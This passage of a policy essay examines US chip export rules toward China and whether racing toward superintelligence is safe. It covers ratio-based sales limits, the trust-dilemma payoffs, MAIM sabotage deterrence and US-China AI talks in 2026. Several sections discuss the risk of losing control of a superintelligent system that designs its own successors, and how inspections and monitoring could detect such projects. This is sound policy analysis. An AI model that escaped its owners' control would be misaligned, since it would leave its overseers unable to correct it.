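Limiting what Huawei can make would slow it more reliably than competing for its customers. Adamson and colleagues recommend barring China from buying the immersion lithography machines that can print advanced chips without EUV, and better enforcing the controls on memory. Phillips-Robins also supports banning the machines, but warns that selling H200s to China makes a ban harder to achieve. The Dutch government has little reason to give up ASML's sales to China while Washington is approving Nvidia's.

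### Renting instead of selling

Hiscott would rather American companies rent chips to foreign customers than sell them, an idea she takes from Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. The chips would stay in data centers in the US or close allies. Cloud companies could check who their customers were, refuse those from China if the government wished, and stop training runs large enough to produce a dangerous model. Customers could use American models without receiving the weights, so they couldn't retrain the models to remove safeguards. American companies would also earn rent for years instead of being paid once.

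Renting is better than selling for earning money without losing control, but that control makes renting unattractive to Beijing. Leicht observes that a government planning to run its economy on AI won't want to depend on foreign data centers that someone can suddenly switch off. Renting would therefore do little to calm the Chinese fears he describes. Private companies are less cautious, and ByteDance and Alibaba already use large numbers of American chips in Southeast Asia.

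How well the US can control rented chips depends on who owns them, and many data centers in Southeast Asia don't belong to American firms. On November 19, 2026, the US began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses to ship such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said it wanted to bring the limits on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The rule supports Hiscott's view that governments can supervise renting, but it also shows that renting needs nearly as much regulation as selling.

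### Selling by ratio

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan proposed a compromise in AI Frontiers in April 2026. They take the administration's wish to export chips as given and ask how it could do this without losing the American lead. Officials had reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the best American ones. This standard is flawed because it rises whenever Nvidia's chips improve, even if Huawei's don't. Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead allow only chips that match the best China can make in commercial quantities. Nvidia's H200 would have failed this test when they wrote, since it had 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C.

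They would also cap the number of chips sold to China. They estimated that the US had 9 to 12 times as much computing power as China, and suggested allowing sales until the ratio fell to about 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, proposed a stricter rule, under which sales would stop whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1 and resume when it rose above that.

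To illustrate such rules, suppose the US has 20 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, a ratio of 10 to 1. An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so selling China 2 million H200s would raise its stock to 4 million and reduce the ratio to 5 to 1. If American buyers would otherwise have bought those chips, the US would have only 18 million, and the ratio would be 4.5 to 1. Both ratios understate the effect on inference, because the H200 has much faster memory than the H100.

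If the American stock grew to 30 million, the ratio would recover to 7.5 to 1, and at 40 million it would reach 10 to 1. Without the sale, the ratio at 40 million would have been 20 to 1, so the sale would still have halved it. The next table shows how many H200s each rule would allow in total if China started with 2 million H100-equivalents and added none of its own.

| US stock (H100-equivalents) | Sales allowed at 8 to 1 | At 9 to 1 | At 10 to 1 (Moolenaar) |
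|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 500,000 | about 220,000 | none |
| 30 million | 1.75 million | about 1.33 million | 1 million |
| 40 million | 3 million | about 2.44 million | 2 million |

Even Moolenaar's rule would allow large sales once the American stock had doubled. Its fixed ratio lets exports grow with that stock, much as the 18-month standard does, so the separate limit on chip quality matters.

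The rules are also very sensitive to errors. If China in the example had 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a US stock of 20 million would leave no room for sales even under an 8-to-1 rule. Moolenaar's threshold lies inside Phillips-Robins and Tan's range of 9 to 12, so officials could use the threshold to justify either a complete ban or substantial sales. Under Epoch AI's later figure of about 7 to 1, every version of the rule would forbid sales for now.

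Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge much of this difficulty. Officials would have to estimate China's existing chips, its production, its legal imports, smuggling and how long chips last, and public estimates of Huawei's output alone differ by a factor of four. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to calculate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that those agencies are poorly suited to commercial research, and that one wrong number could distort a year of sales, with effects that last as long as the chips. They would let policymakers set a higher ratio if they most fear strengthening China and a lower one if they most fear costing American companies business. Strengthening China is the harder mistake to correct, because the US can approve more sales next year but can't recall chips already in China.

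## Whether treating AI as a race with China makes it less safe

People on both sides of the dispute over chip sales talk about winning a race, but they mean different races. Sriram Krishnan of the White House meant market share. Those who fear Chinese military power mostly mean the race to build the most capable systems. Zhao (2026), in *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, adds competition over how widely businesses adopt AI.

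Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, agrees that the US has the better models, but he reports that 67% of Chinese industrial firms use AI in production, compared with 34% of similar US firms. He attributes the difference largely to money. American AI startups raised $109.1 billion from private investors in 2024, about 12 times as much as Chinese startups, and they can sell subscriptions to people who are used to paying for software. Because Chinese consumers expect chatbots to be free, many startups there sell businesses complete systems that solve a particular problem.

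The safety debate in AI Frontiers is mainly about artificial superintelligence (ASI), because the first country to build it might gain an advantage that no rival could reverse. A country that falls behind in market share or adoption loses income but can catch up later. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls the US "obsessed" with reaching human-level AI. If China cares more about adoption, American officials could speed up to win a race that China has not entered. They can't be sure of China's priorities, however, since Chinese firms also build models close to the frontier.

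### The case for racing

Supporters of racing expect the first country with artificial superintelligence to dominate all others militarily, and want that country to be a democracy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of an "eternal 1991", in which the US and its allies would permanently keep the supremacy they had when the Soviet Union fell. He has also argued that a temporary lead could become durable, because AI systems can help build better ones. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop human-level AI.

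A lead could also give developers time for safety. A developer that is a year ahead can stop to test a worrying system, while one that is a week ahead may not dare. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that safety rules need not use up much of the lead. If American developers devoted a tenth of their computing power to safety, a 7 to 1 lead in computing power would shrink only to 6.3 to 1. But a two-month halt in development would use up more than a quarter of the lead if Chinese models are about seven months behind, as Zhao estimates.

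The time gained from a lead is useful only if the leader spends it on safety. A government that expects the winner to dominate forever has a strong reason to keep racing instead.

### Why winning might not help

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the assumptions behind this case but argue that those assumptions make racing a mistake. They make this argument in their AI Frontiers article *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of their paper *The Manhattan Trap* (2024).

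They assume that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, the owner's military power would have to grow too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and the owner would have to be able to prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps through cyberattacks. They also assume that governments are rational, understand what ASI could do and care most about their own survival. They do not try to prove these assumptions, because anyone who wants to race already believes them.

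On these assumptions, an American project close to success would threaten China's existence. China might attack data centers and chip factories before the US finished, using hackers, conventional weapons or even a small nuclear strike. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons why it might not:

- China might not understand the importance of ASI, but then the US would have no rival to race.
- The US might keep the project secret, but China could notice its electricity use, its construction and the movements of its researchers.
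- China might expect to win, but the race would then be so close that the US would have no time to spare for safety.

Spying creates another problem. The US gains little by going first if China can steal the research, but China has more reason to attack if it can't.

If the US did build an AI system that could defeat any army, that system could also defeat the US, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, but they think a decisive advantage makes it more likely, because such an advantage probably requires very rapid progress, perhaps with AI systems designing their successors. Safety methods that worked on one system might then fail on the next before anyone could replace them.

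Even an ASI that obeyed its owners could end American democracy, because the few people in charge of it could overpower Congress, the courts and the army. A crash program to build one would also be secret, so the public might learn of these people's power too late to limit it.

This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a sudden and total victory, but it is weaker if AI improves gradually and rivals stay close, because no country would then gain enough power to justify a war. Katzke and Futerman allow for this, and say that the US can seek a general lead in technology without racing to ASI. But companies and governments can also neglect safety in a gradual race, so this danger remains even if Katzke and Futerman's main assumption is wrong.

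### The trust dilemma

Many supporters of racing would agree that it is dangerous but see no alternative, since China might race whatever the US does. In game theory this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other chooses. Katzke and Futerman think the US and China are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to hold back.

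The difference depends on how much each outcome is worth. The table gives the payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap* and, for comparison, two other sets. Only the order of the payoffs and the gaps between them matter.

| Outcome for one country | *The Manhattan Trap* | Milder dangers | Bigger prize for winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 2 |
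| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of the rival's restraint needed to justify its own | above 1/9 | above 2/3 | no chance is high enough |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival shows restraint. With the milder dangers, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so restraint is better when *p* is above 2/3. The same calculation with Katzke and Futerman's numbers gives a threshold of 1/9. Restraint is better even with much more distrust in their version because they assume that winning alone is far worse than mutual restraint, and that a race between both countries is almost as bad as being left behind.

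If racing alone is worth 5, racing yields 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*, so a country should race even if it is certain that its rival won't. The dispute therefore depends on whether the winner could control its ASI and survive, as Amodei's "eternal 1991" assumes.

Fear of a rival can also outweigh fear of the technology. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of ASI if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If American leaders consider a Chinese ASI as bad as losing control of their own, they will build it. To change their minds, they would have to be convinced that China is less likely to build ASI, or that their own project is more dangerous, than they think.

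### Whether a country could hide an ASI project

Katzke and Futerman think the US and China could monitor each other well enough to maintain restraint. They draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian uses, and when the technology is not yet part of everyday military and economic life. General AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI meets both, because it would need enormous, distinctive data centers and nobody depends on it yet.

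But useful AI may gradually become ASI. Companies already build their largest data centers for commercial models. Satellites can spot these buildings but can't show whether the next model trained there will be a better programming assistant or something far more powerful. Even the developers may not know. If AI develops this way, ASI would no longer be separate from the economy, and a ban would restrict products that businesses want.

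Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or build ASI with much less computing power. They propose other checks, including whistleblowers, outside auditors and the kind of chip-based mechanisms that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favor.

These checks would be more useful than satellites. If auditors could measure how much computing power went into each model, a treaty could limit the size of training runs without defining ASI. The limit would also stop some harmless models, and officials would have to lower it as training became more efficient. How reliable the checks must be depends on the payoffs. A threshold of 1/9 leaves room for serious doubt about the other side, while a threshold of 2/3 requires confidence.

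### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja also expect countries to attack a rival's ASI project, but they want to use the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Earlier in 2025, Hendrycks had proposed a plan called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, states warn that they will sabotage any project that seems about to give a rival total dominance. The methods could range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers and their power supply, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate.

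In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja write that the threat of sabotage is believable because AI projects are easy to disrupt. Data centers are too big and hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chain for advanced chips has a few points that are easily disrupted. They argue that states should discuss what would provoke a response, begin with mild sabotage, and escalate only if a rival ignores it. The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors without human help.

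The threat of sabotage could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If it reduced the value of racing alone from 5 to 3 in the table, restraint would again make sense for a country that was at least two-thirds sure its rival would also hold back. Critics doubt that the threat would have this effect.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country loses its project whether it obeys the threat or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending against sabotage would drain the project's resources, and that rivals could take harsher measures against a country that persisted. Such measures would make the threat more frightening, but they would also bring back the danger of war that MAIM is supposed to reduce.

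Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence succeeds partly because it has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise concludes that the plan in its current form doesn't meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. They note that the US has deterred cyberattacks that would take down its power grid, without saying exactly what would provoke it to retaliate.

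An intelligence recursion could be harder to detect than a power grid failure, because it could happen inside an ordinary company's data center and might look from outside like normal research in which people use AI tools. Arnold bases his critique on this problem and adds that a sudden breakthrough could take states by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be a problem in any ASI race. That is true, but it is a particular problem for their plan, because a government that can't recognize the trigger for an attack may act too early or too late.

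David Abecassis, another critic, argues that recursive self-improvement by AI might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections the process takes months to years, and that inspections would let states set earlier triggers for a response.

MAIM therefore needs inspections almost as much as a treaty does. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and suggest tracking chips and using AI to help inspect data centers. They disagree with Katzke and Futerman mainly about what would persuade governments to allow this monitoring. Katzke and Futerman hope that a shared understanding of the danger will be enough, while Hendrycks and Khoja think states will open their data centers only under threat.

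### China's safety body and the talks of 2026

An agreement requires the Chinese government to take the danger seriously. In AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest examined the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Yet the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It is a network of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad, and it was not equipped to do significant testing itself.

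Elmgren, Singer and Guest found more progress at one of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had published a plan for managing severe risks and tested Chinese and foreign models for those risks. Companies had done less. Seventeen signed safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. None of the Chinese companies that joined an earlier international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it, though companies elsewhere had a mixed record.

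Interest among China's top leaders has since grown. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping warned of "loss of control" over AI in a speech at a Shanghai conference, his first known use of the phrase about AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that he may not have meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control and less dependence on foreign technology. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China nonetheless expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish.

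When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi also agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two governments had held no direct talks on AI safety since May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also develop a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports.

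During Xi's visit to Washington that September, the governments agreed to hold the next round by November and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only ASI. The Chinese government's statement calls the talks a dialogue on AI. On November 11 the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that, according to Bessent, the dialogue had begun.

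The September announcements promised an exchange of views and a way to communicate in an emergency. That falls well short of what Katzke and Futerman want, since neither country agreed to limit its AI development or admit inspectors. But it matches the first step they propose, a dialogue between the two governments. Carnegie Endowment (2026) favors keeping the talks narrow, arguing that a grand bargain is unrealistic but that both sides now have reason to discuss the most extreme risks.

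### Whether chip controls help or hinder an agreement

In Lawder (2026), *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent says Beijing wants to discuss guardrails because the United States leads in AI. On this view, chip controls help by preserving that lead. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests nearly the opposite in DigiChina's forum. She says Chinese leaders paid little attention to the safety of advanced models while their own lagged, and became more interested as the gap closed. If she is right, controls that keep China behind could also delay its interest in safety.

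Katzke and Futerman are less consistent about export controls. Their essay lists American chip restrictions among the signs that the US is moving toward a race, but their paper distinguishes racing from pursuing a general technological lead. Their reasoning about war also implies that a very large lead is risky, because China has less reason to attack an American project if it thinks it can win the race, and controls make winning look less likely.

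Hendrycks and Khoja see dependence on foreign chips as leverage, because cutting off supplies could slow a dangerous project without a physical attack. American chips could also include the location checks they want. But if controls push China to rely on Huawei, the US will have less leverage and fewer chips it can track.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest worry more about the US decision in March 2025 to put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of China's safety network, on its trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but researchers can't be sure when a technical discussion becomes an illegal transfer of technology, so some will avoid the academy. The US could make safety research easier to share without selling China more chips.

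Export controls did not prevent talks in 2026. The US kept its restrictions on memory and chipmaking tools throughout the year. Eight days after Sputnik reported the start of the dialogue, the US also extended its chip rules to overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over hardware still leaves the talks vulnerable to suspicion about each side's motives. That suspicion would matter much more in negotiations over a limit on training, because China would have to accept restraint while it had about a seventh of America's computing power, and trust the US not to use its extra capacity.
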